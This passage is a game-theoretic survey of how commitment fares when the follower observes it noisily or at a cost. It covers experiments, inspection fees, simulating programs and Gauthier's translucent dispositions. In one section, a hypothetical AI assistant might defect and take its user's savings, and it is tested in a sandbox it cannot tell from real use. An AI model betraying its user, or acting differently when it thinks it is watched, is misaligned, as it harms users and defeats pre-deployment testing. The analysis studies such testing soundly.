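Huck and Müller tested whether people play Bagwell's equilibrium or van Damme and Hurkens's. Their payoffs differ from Bagwell's, but the equilibrium probabilities are the same. In early 1998 they recruited 120 economics undergraduates at Humboldt University in Berlin and assigned 40 each to versions with no noise, 1% noise and 10% noise. Half of each group were leaders throughout and the other half were followers. Each person played five rounds, against a different opponent each time, and learned after each round what the other player had really done. Because play at 10% noise was still changing in the fifth round, Huck and Müller ran another session at that noise level with 22 people and ten rounds.

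| | No noise | 1% noise | 10% noise, five rounds | 10% noise, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders choosing S, first round | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 3 of 11 |
| Leaders choosing S, last round | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 9 of 11 |
| Both play S, all rounds | 69% | 74% | 47% | 61% |
| Both play C, all rounds | 22% | 13% | 40% | 24% |

In the first round at 10% noise, most leaders chose C, as Bagwell's equilibrium predicts. With experience, they shifted toward S. In the ten-round session, all eight leaders who had started with C switched to S in the second round, although four of them had just earned 6.40 marks, the highest payoff in the game. Some went back to C in the third round, but from the eighth round on, play settled near the Stackelberg outcome.

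Followers also departed from Bagwell's equilibrium, in which they ignore the signal and always play C. Huck and Müller found that followers who saw an s signal replied with C in just 16 of 212 cases, or 7.5%. Without noise, followers who saw S replied with C 10.4% of the time, presumably to punish the leader, so noise did not make followers more willing to ignore what they saw.

The Stackelberg outcome was slightly more common at 1% noise than with no noise, but the noise itself probably had little to do with the difference. Huck and Müller suspect that players in the version without noise got bored. They understood the game by the second round, and some leaders then seem to have tried C for a change. The noisy versions held people's attention with sealed envelopes and a draw from an urn, while the version without noise used plain decision sheets.

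In their 2000 journal article, which covers four versions of the game, Huck and Müller again find no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. This doesn't refute Oechssler and Schlag's finite-population result, which applies to an indefinitely long run. Both 10% sessions had more than ten leaders, enough for that result to predict simultaneous play eventually, but ten rounds are too few to show what would happen after thousands.

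The experiment is better evidence against Bagwell's equilibrium than for van Damme and Hurkens's. Huck and Müller could not reject the hypothesis that leaders in the last round played S with probability 1 − *e*. But this is a weak test with only 11 leaders, because nine of them choosing S is also compatible with a true rate of 60%. The two who still chose C at the end had done so in nearly every round. They explained afterwards that C felt less risky than S, which is the only action that can give a leader the worst payoff, 1.60 marks. So these two weren't randomising, though a group of people with different fixed habits can look as if they are.

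Huck and Müller think followers mostly treated the signal as if it were the leader's action. Followers who take the signal at face value and followers who play the equilibrium both answer s with S, so they differ only in their replies to c. A face-value follower always replies to c with C, while an equilibrium follower replies with S 49% of the time at 1% noise and 37.5% at 10%. But c signals are scarce once leaders have learned to play S. In the last rounds of the 1% session and the ten-round session, followers saw five c signals in total and answered one with S, which is consistent with almost any explanation of their behavior.

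Earlier rounds supply more cases but don't settle the matter. In the last six rounds of the ten-round session, followers saw 19 c signals and answered only one with S, while the mixed equilibrium predicts about seven S replies. But leaders chose C 21% of the time in those rounds, about twice as often as the equilibrium prescribes, so a c signal was correct about 71% of the time. Followers would therefore have replied with C whether they took the signal at face value or applied Bayes' rule to leaders' actual behavior.

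To separate the explanations, an experimenter would need leaders more reliable than the signal, such as a computer known to play S 99% of the time while the signal errs 10% of the time. A Bayesian follower would then ignore a c signal, while one who takes signals at face value would still act on it. Asking each follower in advance how he would respond to each signal would yield more data, but Huck and Müller decided against this because another experiment they ran with Werner Güth suggested that the method changes how people play.

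Games with only two actions may also make it too easy for the leader to keep the advantage. In *Noisy leadership*, Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002) ran experiments in which followers saw the leader's quantity either exactly or not at all. Each firm had 20 quantities to choose from instead of two, as Hildenbrand (2010) notes in *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their choice, as theory predicts for this kind of noise. Followers who saw nothing tried to guess the leader's quantity and respond optimally. Those who saw it tended to produce slightly more than their best reply, which hurts the leader, and leaders held back their own output. Müller and colleagues suggest that followers regarded equal quantities as fair and punished leaders who produced more. In the journal version, Gueth, Muller and Spiegel (2006) report that the leaders'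 advantage was weaker than predicted.

Noise is probably not the main reason for that shortfall, because Hildenbrand reports the same pattern in quantity experiments where followers always saw the leader's choice exactly. When players met new opponents each round, leaders mostly produced less than the Stackelberg quantity and followers typically produced more than their predicted reply.

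## One-sided errors, coarse observation and private information

Bagwell's signal can mistake either action, S or C, for the other. Many real checks err in only one direction. An inspector searching for a hidden factory may miss it, but he won't find one that doesn't exist. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that Bagwell's theorem needs a "non-moving support", which rules out checks of this kind. With such a check, one of the two signals proves what the leader did, and the equilibria depend on which signal that is.

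### Missed breaches without false alarms

Suppose S always produces the signal s, while C produces c with probability 1 − *e* and s with probability *e*. A c signal now proves that the leader played C.

A follower who expects S therefore plays S after s and C after c. The leader gets 5 from S, and from C she gets

6*e* + 4(1 − *e*) = 4 + 2*e*.

S is better when *e* is below 1/2. The Stackelberg outcome is then a pure equilibrium, and the leader keeps her whole advantage even if nearly half of all breaches would go unnoticed.

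The simultaneous-move outcome survives as well. A follower who is certain of C treats an s signal as a missed breach and still plays C, so the leader would get 3 from S instead of 4. (There is also a mixed equilibrium close to this one, in which the leader plays S with probability *e*/(1 + *e*) and gets 4 + *e*/(1 − *e*).)

Poulsen and Poulsen (2008), in *A note on commitment when there are errors in communication*, reached a similar conclusion about a firm that wants to keep a rival out of its market. The firm either commits to fighting an entrant or accommodates one, and the rival either sees this decision exactly or sees nothing. They found that the firm benefits as much when the rival is likely to see a decision to accommodate as when the rival is likely to see a commitment to fight. In one equilibrium, the firm always commits to fighting even though the rival never sees the commitment.

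A commitment that the rival cannot see can still deter him if he would probably have noticed a decision to accommodate, because seeing nothing is then evidence of the commitment. He must also expect the commitment to begin with, which is a strong assumption if nobody has told him about it.

### False alarms without missed breaches

Now suppose C always produces c, while S produces s with probability 1 − *e* and c with probability *e*. An s signal then proves S, as an unforgeable letter or a cryptographic proof would. The pure Stackelberg equilibrium still disappears, as it does with errors in both directions, even though the leader can usually prove that she kept her commitment. This is because a follower who is certain of S attributes a c signal to error.

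The pure simultaneous-move equilibrium disappears too. If the follower expects C, the leader can play S and prove it with probability 1 − *e*. His best response to proof of S is to play S, so she expects 5(1 − *e*) + 3*e* = 5 − 2*e*, which exceeds 4 if *e* is below 1/2. The follower could deter her only by threatening to play C even after proof of S. Once he had seen the proof, carrying out that threat would give him 1 instead of 2, so it is not sequentially rational.

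Only a mixed equilibrium remains. Let the leader play S with probability *x*. The follower is indifferent after a c signal when S and C are equally likely to have produced it, so

*xe* = 1 − *x*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + *e*).

If he plays S after c with probability *q*, the leader's expected payoffs are

S: 5 − 2*e* + 2*eq*

C: 4 + 2*q*

These are equal when *q* = (1 − 2*e*)/(2 − 2*e*), and the leader's payoff is then 4 + (1 − 2*e*)/(1 − *e*). At a 1% error rate she plays S 99% of the time and gets 4.99.

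| Errors, at a rate of 1% | Leader's payoff in each equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Missed breaches only | 5, 4.01 or 4 |
| False alarms only | 4.99 |
| Both | 4.99, 4.01 or 4 |

A leader who could choose between the one-sided signals might sensibly prefer the one with false alarms. It lowers her payoff by at most a hundredth of a unit and removes the risk of an equilibrium where she gets 4.

The same steps work for any false alarm rate *f* and missed breach rate *m* that add up to less than 1/2. In the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome, the leader gets

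5 − *f*/(1 − *f* − *m*).

With 1% false alarms and 10% missed breaches, the leader loses 0.011 compared with exact observation. With the two rates swapped, she loses 0.112, about ten times as much. False alarms hurt her because they make the follower respond badly when she has kept her commitment. Missed breaches matter much less in this equilibrium because breaches are rare.

The formula also shows that the difference between an error rate of zero and a tiny one matters less than the formal results suggest. With one false alarm in a million, Bagwell's theorem rules out the pure Stackelberg equilibrium, but in the mixed one the leader breaks her commitment only about once in a million times. If one breach in a million is observed as S, the simultaneous-move equilibrium returns, but it requires the follower to be so sure of C that he rejects nearly conclusive evidence of S.

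### Proof of a promise

One-sided errors matter more for promises, because mutual defection hurts both players. Suppose again that Row commits either to copying Column's move or to defecting. If a copier always looks like a copier, and a defector looks like one with probability *e*, then Row gets 2 from copying and 3*e* from defecting. Cooperation is a pure equilibrium as long as *e* is below 2/3, though mutual defection remains a pure equilibrium too.

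If Row can instead prove that it will copy, but the proof fails to arrive with probability *e*, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium outcome. If Column expected defection, Row could copy and get an average of 2(1 − *e*) instead of 0. In the only sequentially rational equilibrium, Row copies with probability 1/(1 + 2*e*), and Column cooperates whenever he sees proof and sometimes when he doesn't. At 1% error, Row gets 1.99 and Column 1.94, almost exactly what they get in the mixed equilibrium with errors in both directions.

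Even when half of the proofs fail to arrive, Row copies half the time and gets 1.50, while Column gets 0.50. With errors in both directions, the cooperative equilibrium ended at an error rate of 40%. So an unreliable proof that nobody can fake may support some cooperation where a more accurate but forgeable signal would not.

### Exact but coarse observation

A signal can also be accurate but leave out detail. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, a leader publicly commits to one of several sets of actions, then chooses an action from that set at the same time as the follower chooses an action. If the sets don't overlap, this is equivalent to a game in which she chooses an action immediately and the follower learns only which set contains it. The equivalence requires the follower to expect, in each set, an action that the leader would have no reason to swap for another in the same set.

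In one example, two firms have unit costs that fall as they produce more. The price is 4 minus total output, and producing *q* costs a firm 3*q* − 0.4*q*². If the leader produces *x* and the follower produces *y*, the leader's profit is *x* − *xy* − 0.6*x*². The table gives the equilibrium output and profit for different kinds of observation.

| What the follower learns | Leader's output | Leader's profit |
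|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.124 |
| The exact output | 1 | 0.400 |
| Whether output is at least 1 | 1 | 0.400 |
| Whether output is at least 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.150 |
| Whether output is above 1/8 but no higher than 1/3 | 0.33 or 0.45 | 0.081 or 0.124 |

A single threshold at 1 benefits the leader as much as exact observation. The follower learns only that she produced at least 1, but he knows she would produce no more than she needs to reach the threshold, so he infers that she produced exactly 1. The threshold only has to rule out the lower outputs that would tempt her. If it is at 1.5 instead, she has to overproduce to reach it and keeps less than a tenth of her advantage.

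In the last row of the table, the leader can do worse than if the follower saw nothing. Suppose the follower learns that the leader's output is outside the range from 1/8 to 1/3, concludes that she produced 1/8, and so produces 0.73. Her best reply to 0.73 would be 0.23, but that is inside the range. Among the outputs outside it, 1/8 is narrowly her best choice, so his belief is consistent with her incentives. She would get only 0.024 by producing 1/8. To avoid this, she produces 1/3 and gets 0.081, about a third less than she would get unobserved.

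It is hard to see why the follower would believe this. A leader who could have had 0.081 would be unlikely to give it up for 0.024, so if her output is outside the range, she presumably expects to do better, and 0.45 is the more natural guess. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* accepts that forward induction eliminates some of these equilibria but gives another example in which the leader still does worse than without commitment. In that example, only one equilibrium is possible once she has picked the other set, so the follower has no better guess.

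In general, if the sets divide the leader's actions into unbroken intervals, she always gets at least her lowest simultaneous-move payoff and never more than her Stackelberg payoff. The lower limit can fail when a set has a gap in it, as in the last row, or when the sets overlap. The number of sets alone doesn't determine what the commitment is worth, because the threshold at 1 and the range from 1/8 to 1/3 both split her outputs into two sets but give her different payoffs.

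A leader is safer when she has more options for commitment. If she can also decline to commit, she is guaranteed at least her lowest simultaneous-move payoff, and if she can commit to any single action, she is guaranteed at least the Stackelberg payoff. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) studied two players who each choose a set of actions to commit to, and found that they can achieve a wide range of outcomes.

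Sometimes a third party, such as a regulator, decides what the follower learns. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* shows that telling the follower only which of two groups the leader's action is in can serve the regulator better than full disclosure or none, depending on whether the regulator cares about consumers, firms or total welfare.

### A leader with private information

With full-support noise, no signal rules out any action, so the follower needs another reason to pay attention to the signal. In *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, the leader has private information that affects her best action, such as her unit cost. Even if the follower knows what she would do at each cost, he doesn't know her cost, so he can't be certain what she has done and has a reason to use the signal.

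In Bagwell's game, as described earlier, ordinary leaders can play S in a pure equilibrium with 1% error if 5% of leaders always play C. This works only because leaders who always play C are more common than errors. If they made up just 0.5% of leaders, a follower who saw c would think S about twice as likely as C, so he would ignore the signal and ordinary leaders would stop playing S.

Having some leaders who always play C is not enough either. If ordinary leaders also play C, the follower is certain of C and ignores every s signal, so the simultaneous-move outcome is still an equilibrium. But suppose that another group, 2% of leaders, always plays S. Both unusual groups are now more common than errors, so the follower does best to act on the signal whatever he expects ordinary leaders to do. An ordinary leader therefore plays S in every equilibrium. Theories of reputation rely on similar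 players with fixed habits.

In Maggi's model, the leader can choose any quantity, and her best quantity depends on her private information. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer quote his main result, which is that when the noise is small, every equilibrium outcome is close to the Stackelberg outcome, except possibly over a range in which leaders with different information all choose the same quantity.

A simple duopoly (not Maggi's own model) shows how observation noise and uncertainty about the leader's cost trade off. The price is 15 minus total output, and the follower's unit cost is 3. The leader's unit cost varies around an average of 3, and only she knows it. The follower sees her output plus a random error. Both the error and her cost are normally distributed. If her cost were known to be 3, the leader would produce 4 when the firms chose simultaneously and 6 as a Stackelberg leader.

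When the signal is higher than the follower expected, he raises his estimate of the leader's output by a fraction *k* of the difference. By Bayes' rule, *k* is the share of the signal's variance that comes from real differences in output. The follower cuts his own output by half of any increase in that estimate, so each extra unit the leader produces lowers his output by *k*/2 on average. In equilibrium, she therefore produces 12/(3 − *k*) on average.

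| Spread of the signal's error, as a multiple of the spread of costs | *k* | Leader's average output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 5.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 5.23 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4.36 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 4.08 |

Only the ratio of the two spreads matters here, so halving both the noise and the variation in costs has no effect. The leader's output rises towards 6 if the noise shrinks while costs stay equally uncertain, and falls towards 4, Bagwell's result, if costs become more predictable while the noise stays the same. A more accurate signal therefore helps the leader, but she loses when the follower knows more about the leader's costs, because the follower then has less reason to look at the signal.

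Kim notes an important limit of Maggi's analysis, which assumes that the leader's private information has no direct effect on the follower's payoff. This is reasonable if the information is about her costs, but not if it is about the market. If she knows that demand is strong and produces a large output to make the follower hold back, he may instead infer that the market is worth expanding into. Kim says that the first mover's advantage may or may not appear in such cases.

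### What the signal is worth to the follower

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer try to explain all these results with their measure of a signal's value, which is the difference between what an informed and an uninformed follower earn in the same equilibrium. They argue that if the follower is free to ignore a noisy signal, the leader's commitment can be valuable only if the signal is valuable to the follower.

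Their own example is a quantity game in which the follower sees the leader's exact action with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing. The leader gets 6 in the simultaneous-move outcome and 7 in the Stackelberg outcome. When *p* is below 2/3, the only equilibrium is the simultaneous-move outcome, and when it is above 3/4, the only equilibrium is the Stackelberg outcome. In both ranges, an informed follower earns the same as an uninformed one, so the information has no value. Between the two thresholds, the leader randomises, and an informed follower earns 3.33 while an uninformed one earns 2.67.

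So above 3/4 the leader has her full advantage even though the information has no value to the follower. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer accept this because a follower who happens to see the leader's action must take it into account. They apply their rule only when the follower can ignore a noisy signal or decline to pay for an exact one.

But the rule also fails in Bagwell's game. At a 1% error rate, the leader plays S 99% of the time in the near-Stackelberg equilibrium, and a follower with the signal earns 2.01. A follower without it would play S and earn the same amount, 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 2.01. The informed follower also plays S after s, and he is indifferent after c, so the signal never raises his payoff. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's own proposition about noisy signals implies this, since a signal has positive value only if it can make the follower strictly prefer a different action. They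 nevertheless attribute the leader's advantage in this equilibrium to a positive value of information.

The leader needs the follower's action to depend on the signal, which can happen even if the follower is indifferent between his actions and gains nothing from the signal. Their argument works better when the follower has doubts about the leader. If 5% of leaders always play C and the error rate is 1%, the follower earns about 2.09 with the signal and 2.05 without it. He would therefore pay up to about 0.04 to receive it, whereas in Bagwell's mixed equilibrium he would pay nothing.

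## When looking at a commitment costs something

Bagwell's follower gets a free signal of what the leader did, but the signal may be wrong. Other followers, like the house seller who can hire a lawyer for $500, can pay to learn exactly what the leader did. If they paid, they would act on what they learned rather than on what they had expected, but they may never choose to pay.

Suppose there is a pure equilibrium in which the leader plays S. The follower correctly expects S, so paying to look wouldn't change his reply, and he doesn't look. His reply then can't depend on what the leader does, which leaves her free to switch to C. If she plays C instead, he again has no reason to look, and neither player wants to change. The only pure equilibrium is therefore the simultaneous-move outcome. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the fee, so a fee of one cent has the same effect as a fee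 of $500.

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) analyses this problem for games with finitely many actions. According to the summary in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005), commitment loses all its value in pure equilibria, but mixed equilibria restore it if the fee for observing is low enough. This closely resembles the result for noisy signals.

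Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer apply their objection to Bagwell here too, since a follower who has some doubt about what the leader did may be willing to pay to look. If 5% of leaders always play C and the rest play S, an exact look is worth 0.05 to the follower, so he pays only if the fee is lower than that. At a fee of 0.01 he always pays, which gives ordinary leaders good reason to play S, but at 0.10 he never pays and they switch to C.

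### Bagwell's game with an inspection fee

Let the fee be *k*, and let the leader play S with probability *x*. The follower can look and match her action, or play S or C without looking. His expected payoffs are

Look and match: 2*x* + 4(1 − *x*) − *k*

S without looking: 2*x* + 3(1 − *x*)

C without looking: *x* + 4(1 − *x*)

Looking is better for the follower than playing S without looking if 1 − *x* is greater than *k*, and better than playing C without looking if *x* is greater than *k*. The follower is therefore willing to look only if the leader plays each action with a probability at least as large as the fee, *k*.

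If she plays C with probability *k*, he is indifferent between looking and playing S without looking. Suppose he looks with probability *r* and otherwise plays S. She gets 5 from S and 4*r* + 6(1 − *r*) from C, which are equal when he looks half the time. There is a similar equilibrium in which she plays S with probability *k* and he either looks or plays C without looking.

| Equilibrium, for a fee *k* below 1/2 | Leader plays S | Follower looks | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
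|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Stackelberg | 1 − *k* | half the time | 5 | 2 + *k* |
| Near-simultaneous | *k* | half the time | 4 | 4 − 3*k* |
| Pure | never | never | 4 | 4 |

In the near-Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader keeps her entire advantage because a follower who looks never gets a false alarm. The follower does better as the fee rises, because the leader plays S less often and he prefers her to play C. At a fee of 0.40, she plays S only 60% of the time and he gets 2.40. Once the fee passes 1/2, he never looks and the leader's payoff drops from 5 to 4.

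Promises work the same way. Suppose Row commits either to copying Column's move or to defecting, and Column can pay *k* to see which. In the cooperative equilibrium, Row commits to copying with probability 1 − *k*, and Column looks a third of the time and otherwise cooperates without looking. On average, Row gets 2 and Column gets 2 − 3*k*. With a fee of 0.1, Column gets 1.70. In the pure equilibrium, both players get 0.

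### Why randomising fails with continuous choices

These equilibria need a leader who is willing to randomise, and many standard models don't have one. In the earlier duopoly, where the price is 15 minus total output, if both firms' unit costs are instead known to be 3, the leader produces 4 when the follower can't see her output and 6 when he can.

Suppose the follower looks with some probability and otherwise produces a fixed amount. The leader's expected profit is then a smooth curve with a single peak as her output varies. If outputs of 4 and 6 were equally profitable, 5 would be better than either, so she has no reason to mix them. If he looked half the time, she would produce exactly 4.8. But he can work that out without paying the fee, so he stops looking, and she goes back to 4.

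Morgan and Várdy prove this for contests, in which rivals spend money or effort to win a prize, as lobbyists do. Suppose the prize is worth 150 to the leader and 100 to the follower, and each side's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If they move at the same time, the leader spends 36, the follower spends 24, and the leader's expected profit is 54. If the follower can see, for free, how much the leader spends before choosing his own spending, she spends 56.25, he cuts back to 18.75, and her expected profit rises to 56.25. Any fee for looking, however small, returns them to 36 and 24. The same happens if each side can choose whether to spend early or late, and sees for free that a rival has acted but not how much it spent.

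*The Fragility of Commitment*, by the same pair, extends the result to price competition between firms with differentiated products. It also covers indirect commitments, such as a move in one market that changes a firm's incentives in another. In all these games, when looking at a commitment carries a small fee, the players get the payoffs they would get if nobody could look.

The contrast with Bagwell's game is weaker when firms produce whole units, as real firms do, because a leader might then randomise between, say, 5 and 6. But telling those two outputs apart raises the follower's profit by at most one sixteenth, when he is earning more than 10, so the mixed equilibrium returns only for fees too small to matter much.

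Uncertainty that the leader can't remove does restore her advantage. Morgan and Várdy compare contests, where the follower can pay to see the leader's effort, with tournaments, where he can pay to see her result. A long jumper who knows exactly how hard his rival will try still doesn't know how far she will jump, so he has a reason to pay to see the distance. Since that distance partly reflects her effort, her effort influences his. If the fee is small enough, the leader in a tournament keeps her whole advantage.

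### Followers and leaders who make cheap mistakes

Players may also be unpredictable because they make mistakes. Quantal response equilibrium, a theory that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed in the 1990s, assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but sometimes err, especially when an error barely lowers their payoff. Each player also allows for the other's errors. This approximate rationality restores the value of commitment in *The Fragility of Commitment*.

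Bagwell's game with a fee of 0.01 shows why. Suppose an advantage of 0.1 makes a player 2.7 times as likely to choose the better of two options as the worse. The odds of choosing the better option are then about 22,000 to 1 when its advantage is a whole unit, but only 1.1 to 1 when its advantage is 0.01, the size of the fee. So these players very rarely make serious mistakes, but they choose almost at random when only the fee is at stake.

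Could the leader always play C here? Looking would then be a waste of money, but such a small waste that the follower would still look nearly half the time. That would make S almost as good for the leader as C, so she would often try it, which would make looking worthwhile. The only equilibrium has her playing S 94% of the time and him looking 63% of the time, and she gets 4.98. (If the players were ten times as sensitive to payoffs, the equilibrium with C would return alongside this one.)

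Continuous choices leave more room for mistakes that barely reduce a player's payoff. In the duopoly, a leader who should produce 4 and produces 4.5 loses only 0.25 out of a profit of 16. If she typically misses her target by half a unit, seeing her output is worth about 0.06 to the follower, and he will usually pay to see it when the fee is well below that.

Experiments that charge a fee for looking, like those in Morgan and Várdy's *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (2004), can be used to distinguish this account from the ordinary mixed equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium of Bagwell's game, the follower looks half the time whether the fee is 0.01 or 0.30. With the error rates above, in the equilibrium nearest the Stackelberg outcome, he looks 63% of the time when the fee is 0.01 and 54% of the time when it is 0.30.

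### Paying to simulate a counterpart

A computer program can be a commitment that others inspect before they act. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a player who can pay to run a copy of the other player's program and learn exactly what it will do. In the main example, a company called Bobble offers Alice an AI assistant to manage her $100,000 in savings. If she trusts the assistant and it cooperates, she and Bobble make $25,000 each. If she trusts it and it defects, Bobble takes $150,000, including her $100,000. If she walks out, neither gains anything.

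Without simulation, Alice walks out. She is in the same position as Column deciding whether to rely on Row's promise, but with different payoffs. Now suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to test the assistant in a sandbox, and the assistant can't tell the test from the real thing. She can't test every time, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she would be tempted to save the $7,000.

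In the cooperative equilibrium, each player's choices keep the other indifferent between their options. If Bobble defects with probability *d*, Alice expects 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* thousand dollars from trusting blindly and 25(1 − *d*) − 7 thousand from simulating first. These are equal when *d* is 7%. Bobble gets $25,000 from cooperating, while defecting yields $150,000 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. Bobble is therefore indifferent when Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five.

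| Cost of simulation | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 83% | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 83% | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 83% | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Lowering the simulation fee doesn't change how often Alice simulates, because that depends on Bobble's temptation to steal, which the fee doesn't affect. A lower fee makes Bobble more honest, and Alice gets all the benefit. If the fee is above $20,000, the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

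At any positive cost of simulating, there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble almost certainly defects and Alice walks out without simulating. Only a subsidy that more than covers the cost removes this equilibrium, because Alice then always simulates and Bobble's best choice is to cooperate. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) points out that a subsidy can be hard to apply in practice, because Alice would be tempted to do a careless test and keep the money.

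### When simulation helps and when it harms

The 2023 paper defines generalised trust games as those in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could visibly commit to an action. It proves that in these games, barring certain payoff ties, a low enough simulation cost creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation.

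Outside such games, the effects of simulation vary. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in guessing a number the other has picked, only the simulator can benefit. Simulation can also hurt the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary. In Bagwell's game with a fee for looking, for example, the follower gets 4 when he can't look but only 2 + *k* in the near-Stackelberg equilibrium, because the leader exploits the chance that he will look.

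Cheap simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another example from the paper, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100, and one then protects his share with a four-letter password. Without simulation, the other partner won't risk guessing it. If she can cheaply simulate his choice, she will steal the money, so he refuses to start the business. In some games, both players gain only if simulation is neither free nor prohibitively expensive, because one is treated unfairly if simulation never happens and the other if it always does.

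Working out whether simulation will help is computationally hard for an arbitrary game. It becomes easy when simulation uses few resources and no payoffs are tied by coincidence, so someone planning to disclose a program could often check first.

### Counterparts whose randomness nobody can predict

All this assumes that simulation reveals the program's actual choice. But a program might use randomness that a copy can't reproduce, in which case Alice learns only the probability of each choice. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues show that this can eliminate the benefit.

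In their version of the trust game, Alice and Bob each make $20,000 if she trusts his robot and it cooperates. If it defects, it takes $100,000 from her. Simulating the robot costs her $2,000 and shows her the odds that it will cooperate. Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still trust it after seeing the odds. He can lower the rate to 85%, where her expected profit just covers the simulation. But she has already spent the $2,000 when she decides whether to trust the robot, so he can lower it further to five sixths, or about 83%, where trusting it earns her nothing on average. Alice foresees that she wouldn't recover the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate, and the only equilibrium is again for her to walk out.

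Being able to commit to a mixed strategy normally helps a leader, but here it hurts Bob, because he can't stop himself from taking the profit that would have made looking worthwhile for Alice. The same failure occurs in every game where the robot can see what Alice does before it acts.

Alice can avoid this problem if she has a safer way to deal with Bob. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially, and the robot can't tell which kind of trust she has chosen. With partial trust, she and Bob each gain $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and she loses only $25,000 to him if it defects. If the robot's cooperation rate falls below about 88%, she prefers partial trust, and Bob's expected profit drops from about $29,000 to $12,000. So Bob keeps the rate at about 88%, which leaves Alice enough to pay for the simulation.

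In equilibrium, Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates 31% of the time and trusts partially without simulating the rest of the time. On average, she makes about $3,400 and he makes about $17,200. Both would otherwise have made nothing. As in the earlier trust game, Bob submits the defecting robot less often when simulation costs less.

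Kovařík and colleagues find that this weaker form of simulation also helps in some games where the players must coordinate as well as trust each other. Where privacy matters, it can be better than exact prediction. For example, the business partner with the password could let a program pick it at random. A simulation would then show only that all 456,976 passwords were equally likely, so he could safely agree to start the business.

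## Dispositions and instructions seen with some probability

Alice can test an AI assistant in a sandbox, but she has to judge from a human business partner's face and manner whether he is the kind of person who keeps agreements. The philosopher David Gauthier called people translucent if others can detect their dispositions more often than by chance, but not always. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he used this idea to argue that even someone who cares only about her own interests should become a person who keeps agreements.

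Gauthier compared two dispositions. A defector always does whatever benefits him most at the time, so he defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A conditional cooperator cooperates when she expects to end up better off than if everyone defected, and otherwise defects. So she keeps an agreement with another conditional cooperator even when she could gain by breaking it.

### When the disposition pays

In Gauthier's version of the game, a defector who exploits a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets *u''* if both cooperate and *u'* if both defect. Let *r* be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other, and *q* the chance that a defector fools a conditional cooperator. In all other meetings both sides defect.

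A conditional cooperator therefore starts from *u'*. She gains *u''* − *u'* if she meets another and they recognise each other, and she loses *u'* if a defector fools her. A defector also starts from *u'* and gains 1 − *u'* whenever he fools someone. Their expected payoffs are

Conditional cooperator: *u'* + *rp*(*u''* − *u'*) − (1 − *r*)*qu'*

Defector: *u'* + *rq*(1 − *u'*)

The conditional cooperator does better if

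*p*/*q* > (1 − *u'*)/(*u''* − *u'*) + (1 − *r*)*u'*/(*r*(*u''* − *u'*))

The first term on the right reflects the temptation to exploit cooperators, and the second reflects the risk of meeting a defector. If *u'* is 1/3, *u''* is 2/3 and half the population are conditional cooperators, the terms are 2 and 1, so conditional cooperators must recognise each other more than three times as often as defectors fool them.

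| Share of conditional cooperators | *p*/*q* must exceed | Highest tolerable *q* if *p* is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 43% |
| 50% | 3 | 30% |
| 10% | 11 | 8% |
| 1% | 101 | 0.9% |

In an earlier essay, Gauthier argued that a conditional cooperator does better than a defector because she has at least some chance of entering an agreement, while a defector has none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that this chance must be large enough to outweigh the losses from occasional exploitation. It adds that people must be able to detect dispositions and must also know how well everyone else can detect them.

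Gauthier's formula leaves out the case in which only one of two conditional cooperators recognises the other. If Ann recognises Bob as a conditional cooperator but Bob takes Ann for a defector, Ann cooperates and Bob defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) amends the model to include such cases.

Small errors in reading dispositions don't matter much in the prisoner's dilemma used so far, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Suppose conditional cooperators make up a share *r* of the population and cooperate only with players who look like conditional cooperators. A conditional cooperator looks like a defector with probability *f*, and a defector looks like a conditional cooperator with probability *m*. Conditional cooperators then do better than defectors if 2*r*(1 − *f*) − (1 − *r*)*m* exceeds 3*rm*. With both error rates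 at 10%, they do better if they make up more than 6.25% of the population. At 30% they must make up more than 37.5%, and at 40% they never do better.

But a conditional cooperator may not act on what she sees. Suppose 99% of the population share her disposition and both error rates are 10%. As in the earlier example with the same numbers, an unfavourable signal still leaves her about 92% sure that the other person shares it too. Like Column facing a possible copier, she needs to be only a third sure, so she cooperates with everybody. Defectors then benefit from everyone's cooperation without cooperating themselves, so they do better and multiply.

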